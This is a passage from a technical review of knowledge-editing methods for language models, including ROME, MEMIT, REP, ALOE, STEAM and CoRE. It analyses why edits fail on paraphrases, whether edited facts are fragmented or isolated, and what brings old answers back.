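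In GPT-J's first layer, the share is 1.00 both between these two men and between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats closely related knowledge in the same way. A simpler explanation is that names ending in the same token have identical keys in this layer, and both product names end in "1". GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. This would also explain why the list of the most similar pairs drops straight from 1.00 to 0.13. Editors normally work in later layers, where the key does reflect the whole name, so these exact matches are a poor guide to ordinary edits.

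Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, tried to reduce spillover by changing the key. They collected the keys of 10,000 subjects, found the directions that these keys have most in common, and removed those directions from the key before calculating the update. They also restricted the new value to two directions, one that raises the new object's logit and one that lowers the old object's. They report much better preservation of unrelated facts than AlphaEdit, with no loss of editing success. The method addresses keys that are too similar, but it isn't designed to bring the keys of reworded names closer together.

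Two questions about one subject are a harder case, because both use the name's key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with an average of 4.9 facts per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. When MEMIT made two edits to the same subject in GPT-J, the cosine similarity of the two keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the edits concerned different subjects. The paper tested six methods, and ROME, MEMIT and PMET all had this problem. The arithmetic predicts this result, because with a share near 1, the second edit replaces nearly the whole value that the first one stored. A method that uses only the name to decide where an edit applies can't separate Darrieux's mother language from her birthplace.

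### Moving the keys with REP

If unstable keys cause the failures on reworded names, bringing those keys closer to the edited one should help. Yan and colleagues tested this with an added module, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), which adjusts a key before it enters the edited matrix:

$$\hat k = g(k)\,p(k) + k.$$

The projection $p$ is a small network that proposes a change to the key, and the gate $g$ gives one number for each token that controls how much of the change to apply. In use, the module leaves a key alone unless its gate exceeds a threshold of 0.9. Yan and colleagues train the module for ten steps for each edit, on the keys of reworded names in different contexts and question templates. The loss is

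$$\mathcal L = -\left|\frac{\hat k_s^\top C^{-1}k_*}{\lVert \hat k_s\rVert}\right| + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat k_*, k_*),$$

where $\hat k_s$ is the adjusted key of a variant. The first term rewards whitened similarity to the edited key. Dividing by the length of $\hat k_s$ is necessary because the module otherwise lowered the loss just by making keys longer. The second term keeps the edited key where it was. REP therefore trains for invariance in the key, and the new answer plays no part in the loss.

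Because the first term uses an absolute value, a strongly negative similarity lowers the loss as much as a strongly positive one, even though it would apply the edit with the opposite sign. Yan and colleagues note that some variants start with negative similarity. They describe the training as contrastive, but neither term includes an unrelated key that should be kept dissimilar, so only the gate and the term that holds the edited key in place can protect other facts.

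For each subject, half of the variants ("seen") were used to train REP, and the other half ("new") were kept for testing. The table shows results for single edits to Llama-2-7B on CounterFact, in percent.

| Method | Paraphrase | Reworded name, seen | Reworded name, new | Shuffled name, seen | Shuffled name, new | Long text before, new | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 63.8 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 13.0 | 13.7 | 89.8 | 96.1 |
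| ROME with REP | 66.9 | 88.0 | 75.5 | 59.9 | 28.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 |
| MEMIT | 71.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 94.3 | 91.2 |
| MEMIT with REP | 74.2 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 58.9 | 45.2 | 94.2 | 90.8 |
| EMMET | 63.0 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 16.3 | 16.5 | 83.0 | 93.8 |
| EMMET with REP | 68.4 | 94.4 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 42.5 | 88.6 | 92.2 |

REP acts only on the key, so the gains are good evidence that unstable keys cause some of the failures. For new reworded names, ROME's success rises by 12.9 points, about half the 27-point gain on names from the training set. The module has learned some general features of the variants, but it has also partly memorised the ones it was trained on.

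The paper's headline gain of 66.4 points is EMMET's improvement on shuffled names that were in the training set. A shuffled name such as "ia Sloven" isn't a paraphrase, and it isn't obvious that a good model should answer as if the question were about Slovenia. The gain is 26 points on new shuffled names and 22 on new reworded names, which are closest to what a user might type.

Scores on CounterFact's own paraphrases rise by only two to five points. This agrees with the earlier comparison, since a module that corrects the key can't do much about wording that comes after the name. The gate may also stay shut on many of these prompts. REP doesn't bring ROME to 100% even on reworded names it trained on. Yan and colleagues don't report the similarities after adjustment, so we can't tell whether the remaining failures occurred because the keys were still too far away or because the edit reached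 later layers that didn't use it.

The damage to other facts depends on the model. On Llama-2-7B, locality falls by at most 1.6 points, and the paper's introduction presents this as a general result. The losses reported in the appendix for Qwen2-7B are much larger. Locality falls from 95.6% to 91.0% for ROME, from 90.3% to 81.8% for MEMIT and from 92.5% to 76.4% for EMMET. EMMET also has one of the largest gains on that model, from 30.0% to 87.1% on new shuffled names, and a gate that opens too readily would produce both this gain and the loss of locality.

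On zsRE, the benefit for new reworded names is similar. With ROME on Llama-2-7B, success rises from 44.2% to 58.0%, while reliability falls from 92.1% to 90.0% and locality doesn't change. All of these experiments make one edit at a time. Yan and colleagues don't establish whether the method would work for many edits or for several related facts.

### Learning where the edit applies with ALOE

REP corrects some keys but still relies on ROME's linear rule, under which the change grows in proportion to similarity. *ALOE*, from September 2026, replaces this rule with a learned switch. The original matrix stays as it was, and each edit $i$ adds its own output:

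$$F(h) = Wh + \sum_i u_i\,g_i(h), \qquad g_i(h) = \phi\big(\alpha_i(a_i^\top \bar h - \tau_i)\big).$$

The vector $h$ enters the matrix, and $\bar h$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The address $a_i$ determines which inputs receive the edit, and the write vector $u_i$ carries the new fact. The function $\phi$ is exactly zero when the match is well below the threshold $\tau_i$, and it rises towards 1 above the threshold. With ROME, an unrelated key with a share of 0.2 always receives a fifth of the change. With ALOE, the same key can receive none of the change, and a paraphrase with only moderate similarity can receive nearly all of it.

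Training begins with the address. Two linear maps, one for questions and one for stored edits, score how well a question matches an edit. The loss ranks paraphrases of the edit above prompts about other relations of the same subject, and requires a margin between paraphrases and inputs that should keep their old answers. The stored edit is represented by the whole request instead of just the subject's name, so the address can also reflect the relation. This targets the problem Duan and colleagues identified.

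The second stage adjusts the addresses to the hidden states that occur while the model generates text. For each edit, $\mathcal P_i$ contains states that should receive it and $\mathcal N_i$ contains states that should not. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{addr}} = \frac1n\sum_i\Big[m_i - \min_{h\in\mathcal P_i} a_i^\top h + \max_{h\in\mathcal N_i} a_i^\top h\Big]_+^2,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is zero only when the worst-matching positive state scores at least $m_i$ higher than the best-matching negative one. This is the ordering that the arithmetic requires, with every equivalent input above every unrelated one. Calibration then sets each threshold so that, where the two groups can be separated, the worst negative state gives a gate of zero and the worst positive state gives 0.9. Finally, the method fits all the write vectors together, because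 one edit can leak through another's gate, and trains them to produce the new answers.

The experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets, with 839 to 1,301 edits in each model. Of the three usual measures, ALOE scored high on reliability (95.5% to 99.9%) and locality (98.1% to 100%) but low on generality, the score on rephrased questions (21.7% to 47.2%). ROME and MEMIT lost most of their edits on the two Llama models after the same number of edits, so comparing ALOE with them mainly tests whether a method can handle many edits. AlphaEdit is a more informative comparison because, with Llama-2-7B on zsRE, it reached 89.1% generality and 100% locality, whereas ALOE's generality was 46.4%. Preserving other facts therefore does not fully explain ALOE's poor generality, although AlphaEdit was much less consistent in other tests. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct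 on CounterFact, for example, AlphaEdit's generality was 81.3% but its locality was only 32.5%.

Most of ALOE's remaining errors occur because the gate barely opens for most rephrased questions, so they don't receive much of the edit. On 256 CounterFact edits, the average gate was 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rephrased ones. At least a fifth of rephrased questions still get the new answer, and an average of 0.057 is too low for that many gates to be fully open, so some partly open gates must be enough. In other cases the gate opens but the model still generates the wrong text, so the error comes from the write vector.

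The learned address did far better when the researchers tested it by itself. On subjects and wordings that weren't in its training data, it recognised 99.1% of matching questions, compared with 18.0% for raw hidden states. It picked the right relation from 16 candidates about the same subject 85.8% of the time, compared with 31.2% for raw hidden states. Comparing raw hidden states is evidently a poor way to decide which questions share an answer, and training can improve on it a lot.

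Some generalization to paraphrases is then lost between this test and the finished editor. The second stage collects its states while the model continues each request. If those requests mostly use the original wordings, the stage could fit the gates closely to them and undo some of the effect of training on paraphrases. The ablations are consistent with this explanation but not conclusive. Removing the second stage lowered reliability by 55 points. Removing calibration lowered reliability by 24.8 points and locality by 96.5, but slightly improved generality. An obvious next experiment would be to include generated continuations of paraphrases among the positive states, since the minimum in the loss would then apply to the wordings that now fail.

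## Measurements inside edited models: is the fact stored in fragments?

Correcting the keys with REP made some edits work on reworded names but hardly helped with CounterFact's own paraphrases. The remaining failures may occur because the model stores a single fact in several pieces and an edit changes only some of them. Papers on editing make at least three different claims of this kind, and each needs separate evidence.

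Split storage, the usual meaning of a "fragmented representation", means that the network uses different weights for different wordings of the same fact. For example, it might use one set of weights to complete the edit prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and another set to complete the paraphrase "Danielle Darrieux, a native" the same way. Changing only the first set would then leave the paraphrase with its old answer, and changing both sets would correct it.

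Isolation means the new fact sits apart from what the model already knew about the new object. The edited model would produce "English" for Darrieux from a hidden state unlike its hidden states for other English speakers. We would then expect the model to state the new fact but have trouble combining it with other facts. Isolation gives no reason to expect failures on paraphrases, because every wording could lead to the same isolated fact.

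Survival means that the old fact remains in the network beside the new one. Some inputs should then bring back "French" specifically, even when nothing in the prompt suggests it. A weak form of survival is almost certain after a ROME edit, which makes a small change to only one matrix. We need to know whether what remains of the old fact causes the failures.

### Do different wordings use different neurons?

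Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested split storage on facts that models had learned in pretraining. They looked at the neurons of each MLP, which are the individual numbers in the key. To measure how much a neuron contributes to an answer, they raised it in 20 steps from zero to its actual value $\bar w$ and added up the gradients of the right answer's probability $P$. This approximates

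$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha.$$

If only this neuron changes, the integral equals the drop in the answer's probability from setting the neuron to zero. A neuron that raises "French" from 0.57 to 0.60 therefore scores 0.03. Neurons that score above a threshold are the "knowledge neurons" for that wording.

Chen and colleagues found neurons for different wordings of 27,610 facts from ParaRel. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons found for at least two wordings by the total number of different neurons found. Suppose three wordings have four neurons each, and the only overlap is one neuron that the first two wordings share. The score is then 1/11, or about 0.09, because one of the eleven different neurons is shared. They call a fact inconsistent if its score is below 0.1.

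By this rule, 77% of facts in Llama-3-8B were inconsistent under all three attribution methods, compared with 55% in Llama-2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. Even the consistent facts in Llama-3-8B had an average score below 0.2, so most of the neurons attributed to them appeared for only one wording.

Overlap could be low even if the model stores the fact only once. The model has to process "native" and "mother language" differently before it looks up the fact, and some of the neurons may only process the wording. The threshold also exaggerates small differences, since a neuron just above it for one wording and just below it for another counts as unshared. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two nearly identical prompts, or between prompts about unrelated facts. The three attribution methods give similar results, but they all integrate gradients in much the same way and could share errors.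 Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference in overlap between consistent and inconsistent facts, but this was inevitable because they had sorted the facts by overlap.

Their editing experiments are better evidence because they change the neurons and check the answers. Erasing a fact meant setting the weights attached to its neurons to zero. Updating it meant subtracting a multiple of the old object's word vector from those weights and adding the same multiple of the new object's. The table shows the results for inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B, in percent. Erasure succeeds if the model no longer gives the right answer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large rise means the edit damaged the model more generally.

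| Change | Neurons chosen from | Success, same wording | Success, other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | One wording | 34 | 4 | 90 | 5 |
| Erase | All wordings together | 36 | 40 | 50 | 105 |
| Erase | Consistency-aware score | 34 | 30 | 88 | 9 |
| Update | One wording | 29 | 8 | 86 | 8 |
| Update | All wordings together | 29 | 33 | 66 | 93 |
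| Update | Consistency-aware score | 29 | 29 | 80 | 14 |

Erasing the neurons of one wording seldom affected the others, as split storage predicts. For consistent facts, this erasure succeeded on 28% of the original wordings and 30% of the others. Changing the neurons of all wordings together affected the other wordings but did a lot of damage. For example, when Chen and colleagues used this method to try to turn the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus from a mayor into a general, the model wrote a muddled biography with both military and mayoral posts.

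However, about two-thirds of erasures failed even on the wording used to identify the neurons. Much of what produces the answer must lie outside these neurons, so we can't use them to locate the whole fact.

The consistency-aware score was meant to avoid the damage. For each neuron, it takes the average attribution over all wordings and subtracts a penalty for variation between them:

$$\text{CAS} = 0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma.$$

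The method then edits only the neurons with high scores. For erasure, this raised success on other wordings from 4% to 30% with little extra damage, while success on the original wording stayed at 34%. The test appears to use the same wordings that were used to select the neurons, so it is unclear how well the method would work on new ones.

Chen and colleagues take this gain as support for their view that knowledge neurons belong to the query instead of the fact. But the method finds neurons that matter for all the wordings, and no such neurons would exist if each wording had a completely separate store. The result is consistent with wordings sharing some neurons and also having some of their own.

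Locate-then-edit results suggest the same thing. ROME's single change at the end of the name worked on most of the CounterFact paraphrases that Yan and colleagues tried. This shows that an edit can work on a reworded question without finding every copy of the old fact. The fact may still be stored in separate copies, since a strong new value might override several of them at once.

Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose a broader idea, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They conjecture that ordinary training can split one concept into disconnected pieces inside a network and tangle unrelated concepts together, even when the network's outputs are right. The conjecture is about neural networks in general, so we can't use it to determine whether split storage explains a particular failed edit.

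### Does the edited fact sit apart from existing knowledge?

In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for isolation in 1,000 CounterFact edits. For each edit, they collected other Wikidata facts with the same new object. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to London, for example, these are facts whose object is London, such as the location of Big Ben. They kept the facts that the unedited model completed correctly and recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, layer by layer. They then did the same for the edited fact's prompt in the edited model.

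A hidden state has thousands of components, so the paper plots the states in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the points vary most. In the examples shown, the states for the known London facts move through the layers as a group, while the state for the edited fact takes a different path from the middle layers on.

There is no comparison with a real London fact left out of the group. Such a fact might also sit somewhat apart from the others, because each prompt has its own subject and wording. The projection could also hide similarities in directions it leaves out.

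Their cosine measurements are more informative because they compare the same prompt before and after the edit. For each layer, they averaged the states of up to 64 known facts about the new object to get an anchor. After a ROME edit to GPT-J, the state for the edited prompt didn't move towards this anchor. Its similarity to the anchor followed much the same pattern as in the unedited model, gradually declining in later layers, even though the model now answered "London". This is some evidence of isolation, but we don't know how close an ordinary London fact would come to the anchor. Cosine similarity also depends heavily on directions that all hidden states share, as the whitening example showed for keys.

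Jeong and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. For known facts, the probability of the object rose gradually through the layers. For edited facts, it rose sharply in the middle layers and then levelled off. They read this as a shortcut that bypasses the model's normal reasoning. It could also reflect the strength of the edit, since ROME searches for a value that makes the new object very probable, whereas for known facts the model only had to rank the right word first. Comparing edited and known facts with equal final probabilities would separate the two explanations.

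Cao and colleagues split the log-probability of each answer into contributions from the attention and MLP parts of every layer, and compared these before and after an edit. With ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE, most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and later layers. IKE only puts the new fact in the prompt, so its similarity to ROME suggests that weight edits don't produce the new answer in a wholly abnormal way. But each contribution is a total for the attention or MLP part of a layer, which could hide differences between individual neurons.

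Jeong and colleagues' remedy, STEAM, adds a penalty to the search for the new value:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{NLL}} + \mathcal L_{\text{KL}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell}\big[1 - \cos(h^\ell, \varphi^\ell)\big].$$

The first two terms are the same as ROME's. In the third, $h^\ell$ is the state of the edited prompt at layer $\ell$ and $\varphi^\ell$ is the anchor. The sum covers the $N$ layers from 13 to 17, and $\lambda$ is 5. The third term pulls Darrieux's new language towards other facts about English. It compares the edit with facts about other subjects, not with rewordings of the edit, so it isn't an invariance objective.

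The table shows the effect on CounterFactPlus, a harder version of CounterFact with questions that need a second fact. For example, after an edit that makes Apple the creator of Skype, one question is "Who founded the company that created Skype?" Scores are in percent.

| Model and method | Paraphrase | Paraphrase with STEAM | Two-fact question | Two-fact question with STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
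| GPT-J, ROME | 99.5 | 99.5 | 32.4 | 37.0 |
| GPT-J, R-ROME | 99.3 | 99.4 | 31.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, ROME | 97.9 | 98.0 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, R-ROME | 95.8 | 96.8 | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 99.0 | 99.2 | 42.8 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, R-ROME | 98.4 | 99.1 | 41.7 | 47.4 |
| GPT-J, PMET, 816 edits | 96.4 | 96.0 | 33.9 | 35.5 |

Generality hardly changes. The paraphrase test uses CounterFact's lenient scoring rule, and the scores were already so high that they had little room to improve. A stricter test could still show a benefit, but these results are not evidence that isolation causes failures on reworded questions.

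Isolation predicts the gains on two-fact questions, but they are small. For layers 13 to 18 with $\lambda = 5$, Jeong and colleagues report 37.0% in one analysis of GPT-J and 35.7% in another, so differences of a point or two may be noise. A simpler explanation for the gains is that pulling a state towards many facts about Apple could make words associated with Apple, including "Steve Jobs", more likely without improving the model's reasoning. One could check this by asking for the founders of companies unrelated to Apple and seeing whether "Steve Jobs" comes up more often.

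Jeong and colleagues show that STEAM also brings the edited path closer to the known facts, in both the pictures and the cosine measurements. Since the penalty directly trains the model to do this, the result shows that training worked, but not that isolation caused the original failures.

### What brings the old answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text is added. They tried three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object repeated several times, and a question such as "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?"

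In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's edits reverted on 73% of the CounterFact prompts with a Wikipedia summary, and PMET's on 70%. These figures don't measure how common reversion is, because the researchers built the test set by editing facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping the prompts on which an edited model went back to the old answer.

The set is still useful for studying how the reversals happen. Xie and colleagues ran an edited model on the plain prompt and again with the added text. They then repeated the plain run, replacing one token's hidden state at one layer with its counterpart from the other run. Replacing the state at the end of the name lowered the probability of the new answer, mainly in the early layers. Replacing the state at the last token of the prompt mattered mainly in the late layers, where it made the old answer more probable than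 the new one. The second result is unsurprising, because the last token's state already contains most of the model's answer by the late layers.

The logit lens showed that, at the name, the added text made the new answer less probable in roughly layers 5 to 15, but the old answer still ranked behind it. So the text seems to weaken the edit there without reviving the old fact. A changed key would explain this, because less of the edit would then be applied, but Xie and colleagues didn't measure the keys.

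The old answer gained its lead later, at the last token. Each attention part has several heads, which draw separately on earlier tokens. A few heads in the late layers wrote the old answer strongly into the final state. Xie and colleagues set these heads' output to zero and measured the average probability of each answer, in percent.

| Model | Edit | Old answer, all heads | Old answer, heads removed | New answer, all heads | New answer, heads removed |
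|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 57.2 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 56.9 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.8 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.7 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.0 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 22.2 |

The heads clearly contribute to the old answer, but in all six cases it remains more probable on average than the new one after they are removed. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, the old answer loses 21.6 points and the new one gains 4.2. Most of the lost probability goes to other words, so the heads weren't simply suppressing a new answer that the model would otherwise have given. Removing the same number of other late heads would show how much of the drop is specific to these heads.

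Xie and colleagues then split each head's output into separate directions, using singular value decomposition of its output matrix. They removed the 10% of directions that did most to raise the old answer. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, this lowered the old answer from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the new one from 16.1% to 22.7%. When they translated the removed directions into words, the old answer came up far more often than the new one, which was to be expected because they had chosen those directions for supporting the old answer.

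The main difficulty is that the added text contains the old answer. Some attention heads copy words from earlier in the prompt, and a head that copied "French" from the question about Darrieux would produce all these measurements even if the edit had completely erased her mother language from the model. This effect can be strong. In the CHED control, a sentence naming a false object often made even an unedited model give that object as its answer. Xie and colleagues could separate memory from copying by naming a third language. If the same heads promoted "German" just as strongly after "Is German the language of Danielle Darrieux?", copying would explain the result. If they promoted only "French", the old fact would probably still be affecting the output.

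A smaller experiment on unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain information, partly avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget facts about 50 topics, then searched automatically for strings that made it answer again. They found 50 such cases across 26 topics. Removing the top 10% of directions from the late heads involved lowered the probability of the forgotten answer from 54% to 29%. Because the search didn't start from the answer, it is more plausible here that the facts survived the training, although the strings could still contain hints. The training method also differs from ROME and MEMIT, so the result may not apply to edits.

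The attributions of Cao and colleagues are also relevant to whether the old fact survives an edit. After successful edits, attention and MLP parts in the middle layers jointly lowered the probability of the old answer. The model may still retrieve the old fact and then suppress it, or it may retrieve less of it in the first place. Cao and colleagues didn't test these explanations by switching any of the parts off. They report that steering attention together with the running hidden state installed new answers well, while steering the MLPs alone did little. This shows where steering can install a new answer, but an ordinary edit may take effect elsewhere, and the old fact may also be stored elsewhere.

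### Pictures of hidden states in multimodal models

The multimodal papers rely more on visualizations. The pizza study examined only the model's outputs. *Beyond Binary Edits* presents a similarity map as evidence of fragmentation inside the model. The map is a grid showing the cosine similarity between every pair of hidden states at the edited layer for ten variants of an input, with darker cells for more similar states. The grid for the paper's method, ASAM, is darker than the one for WISE.

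ASAM's training penalizes differences between these states, so we'd expect a darker grid whether or not those differences had caused any failures. Its comparison of penalties also suggests that similarity alone doesn't determine generality. With BLIP-2 on visual questions, a penalty on low cosine similarity gave 87.0% generality, while ASAM's penalty on the overall spread of the states gave 94.0%. For captions, the figures were 83.1% and 86.2%. Without a similarity map for the cosine version, we can't tell whether its states were less alike or whether equally similar states led to worse answers.

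Another figure in the same paper shows how hidden states move as changes to the input grow. Small changes produce a ring of points, and beyond a size of about 0.001 the points line up in one direction. The paper presents this as the boundary where changes begin to affect meaning. To support that interpretation, the figure would need labels showing which variants keep the same meaning or get the right answer, and it has none.

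*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* plots original and reworded prompts before, during and after an edit with MEND. The two groups overlap in the unedited model, drift apart during the edit and remain apart afterward. Adding the paper's own method, ODEdit, keeps them together but barely changes MEND's generality. On BLIP-2, generality is 97.2% for visual questions with or without ODEdit, and it rises from 62.8% to 64.4% for captions. On MiniGPT-4, it rises by one point for questions and falls slightly for captions. The plots appear to show fragmentation developing, but if the gap between the groups were a major cause of failed paraphrases, closing it should have helped more.

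The plotting method may also explain part of the gap. The paper uses t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that close neighbours stay close but doesn't preserve larger distances. The paper measures how much the two groups overlap along the horizontal and vertical axes, which have no fixed meaning in a t-SNE plot. Rotating the plot could change the overlap without moving any point relative to the others.

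Even an exact measurement of the distance between hidden states wouldn't establish why an edit fails, because only some differences between the states affect the answer. Suppose a state has two components and the model says "English" whenever the second is positive. The edit prompt has the state (10, 1). One paraphrase has (2, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the edit prompt, and another has (10, −1), with a similarity of 0.98. Only the first paraphrase gets the new answer, although the second has the higher similarity. Much of a penalty on all differences would fall on the first component, which doesn't affect the answer here.

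To find out whether the differences cause failures, researchers would have to change the hidden states in an edited model and see whether its answers change. For reworded inputs on which the edit fails, they could move the hidden states at the edited layer part of the way towards the state of the edit prompt. As controls, they could move the same states equally far in random directions, or towards the state of an unrelated edit's prompt. The change has to be made at an early enough layer, because copying the last token's state from a late layer would also copy the answer, as in the experiment of Xie and colleagues.

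REP's gains on new names come closest to such a test. If a multimodal model showed a similar gain, and the control movements didn't produce it, that would show that differences at the edited layer cause some of the failures. If the old answer persisted even when the states nearly matched, the cause would be in later layers or at other tokens, and a penalty that aligns these states would target the wrong place.

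## Objectives that make a text edit hold across contexts

The earliest invariance objectives compared only the model's outputs. KnowledgeEditor, the weight-predicting network of De Cao and colleagues, has a training loss that covers a set $\mathcal P^x$ containing the question $x$ and its paraphrases:

$$\min_\phi \sum_{\hat x\in\mathcal P^x} -\log p_{\theta'}(y^*\mid\hat x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x'\in\mathcal O^x}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x')\big)\le m.$$

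Here $\phi$ stands for KnowledgeEditor's own weights. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more, so the constraint limits changes to the answers for other inputs, $\mathcal O^x$. The limit $m$ starts loose and shrinks by a fifth whenever more than 90% of the edits succeed. After training, the editor receives only $x$, so its weight changes have to carry over to wordings it was never given.

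De Cao and colleagues also trained a version without paraphrases. On a fact-checking task, where an edit flips a claim between true and false, training with paraphrases raised success on reworded claims from 82.7% to 95.3%. On zsRE, success rose from 86.5% to 91.2% on machine-made paraphrases and from 92.1% to 94.5% on human ones. Failures fell by about a third on both kinds of paraphrase, so the editor had learned more than the quirks of machine translation. Reliability and locality changed by less than a point.

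MEND's training loss also uses a second wording of the edited input, but Mitchell and colleagues never removed it in their ablations, so its contribution is unknown. For GPT-style models, they used Wikipedia passages instead of questions. The edit changed how a passage continued, and the equivalent input was the same passage with up to half of its tokens removed from the start. In 2021, MEND was therefore already being trained to produce the same continuation from less preceding text.

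ROME and MEMIT vary the text before the prompt instead of the wording. As well as the key, they average the loss on the new object over short texts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, placed before the name $s$ or the prompt $p$:

$$k_*=\frac1N\sum_{j} k(x_j+s),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{edit}}=\frac1N\sum_j -\log p(y^*\mid x_j+p).$$

When Meng and colleagues ran ROME for comparison with MEMIT, they used ten texts of five tokens and ten of ten tokens.

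If the edited key is the mean of the keys in $N$ contexts, the shares described earlier average exactly 1 across those contexts. Suppose that, after whitening, the key at "Darrieux" is (1, 1) in one context and (1, −1) in another. An edit that uses only the first key has a share of 0 in the second context. With the average key, (1, 0), both contexts have a share of 1. Other contexts can still have keys far from the average.

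Averaging the loss over contexts doesn't ensure that an edit holds in each one. ROME stops its search once the average loss falls to 0.05. With 20 contexts, 19 could have a loss near zero while the last has a loss of 1, which means the model gives the new fact a probability of only 37% in that context. These objectives also don't limit how much the model's internal states differ between contexts.

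### Harder contexts and a penalty on spread: CoRE

MEMIT's random texts are also too easy. They begin with common words such as "The", "Because" or "You" and seldom relate to the fact. Park and colleagues, who built the CHED benchmark, developed a method called CoRE that instead uses 15 sentences for each edit, with five built around the subject, five around the old object and five around the new one. The hidden state at the end of the subject's name varied much more across these sentences than across MEMIT's, while adding more sentences of the same kind made little difference.

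CoRE also adds a penalty to the search for the new value:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{prefix}}=\frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i^\ell-h_j^\ell\rVert^2.$$

The vector $h_i^\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ in context $i$, $D$ is its number of components and $L$ is the number of layers in the sum. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edit is at layer 3, the sum covers the next 28 layers and $\lambda$ is 0.04.

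Suppose one layer has the states (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 2) in three contexts. The squared distances between pairs of states are 1, 4 and 5, which add up to 10, so the penalty is 0.04 × 10 / 2 = 0.2. This adds as much to the loss as a drop in the new object's probability from 0.90 to 0.74. Moving every state halfway to the mean would reduce the penalty to 0.05.

The sum over pairs equals $N$ times the sum of squared distances from the mean state, so CoRE penalizes variance. It doesn't divide by the number of pairs, which is 105 for 15 contexts, so adding contexts makes the penalty stronger unless someone lowers $\lambda$. The paper is ambiguous about which token the states come from, because it refers both to the value vectors at the end of the name and to states that arise while the model generates the new object. The choice of token matters because aligning late states at the end of the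 prompt would be close to aligning outputs.

To motivate the penalty, Park and colleagues made 1,000 MEMIT edits, put 15 CHED sentences in front of each prompt and compared the states at the end of the name. These states were farther apart than in the unedited model, and the difference tended to grow in later layers. They interpret this as overfitting to particular contexts.

Unequal keys could produce the same result. If the edit's share is 0.9 in one context and 0.4 in another, it adds different amounts of the same vector to the two states, and the distance between them can grow by up to half that vector's length. CoRE's penalty can't make the keys more alike, because it acts only on the search for the value. It can lead that search to a value that later layers process similarly in every context, or to a weaker value.

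The table shows results after 1,000 edits, in percent, under CHED's strict scoring rule. "Harder contexts" is CoRE without the penalty.

| Model and method | No context | Sentence related to old object | Sentence naming old object | Paraphrase | Other subjects | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, MEMIT | 90.9 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 73.2 | 34.7 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3, harder contexts | 92.7 | 80.1 | 49.8 | 79.1 | 35.3 | 47.6 |
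| Llama-3, full CoRE | 92.4 | 83.1 | 55.4 | 79.7 | 34.8 | 47.6 |
| Mistral, MEMIT | 86.5 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 72.3 | 25.9 | 45.8 |
| Mistral, harder contexts | 86.6 | 74.2 | 58.8 | 71.8 | 24.2 | 45.1 |
| Mistral, full CoRE | 88.3 | 79.8 | 63.0 | 77.1 | 25.6 | 45.3 |

Both changes help, but which one helps more depends on the model. After sentences related to the old object, harder contexts add 7.4 points on Llama-3 and the penalty adds 3.0. On Mistral, harder contexts add 3.2 points and the penalty adds 5.6. With 1,000 edits, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the sentences for one fact tend to succeed or fail together. The penalty's effect is therefore fairly clear on Mistral and less certain on Llama-3. Park and colleagues didn't try the penalty with MEMIT's own texts, so we don't know whether it would help without the harder contexts.

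CoRE has little effect on locality or general ability. It doesn't repair the damage that MEMIT does to other subjects. The unedited models score 48.1% and 40.3% on those subjects.

The sentences that name the old object may be an unfair test because CoRE may have trained on them. CoRE trains on 15 sentences per fact that contain the subject or one of the objects. CHED has exactly 15 such sentences per fact, and Park and colleagues don't say whether they are the same ones. The related sentences are safer evidence because their generator had instructions to leave those names out.

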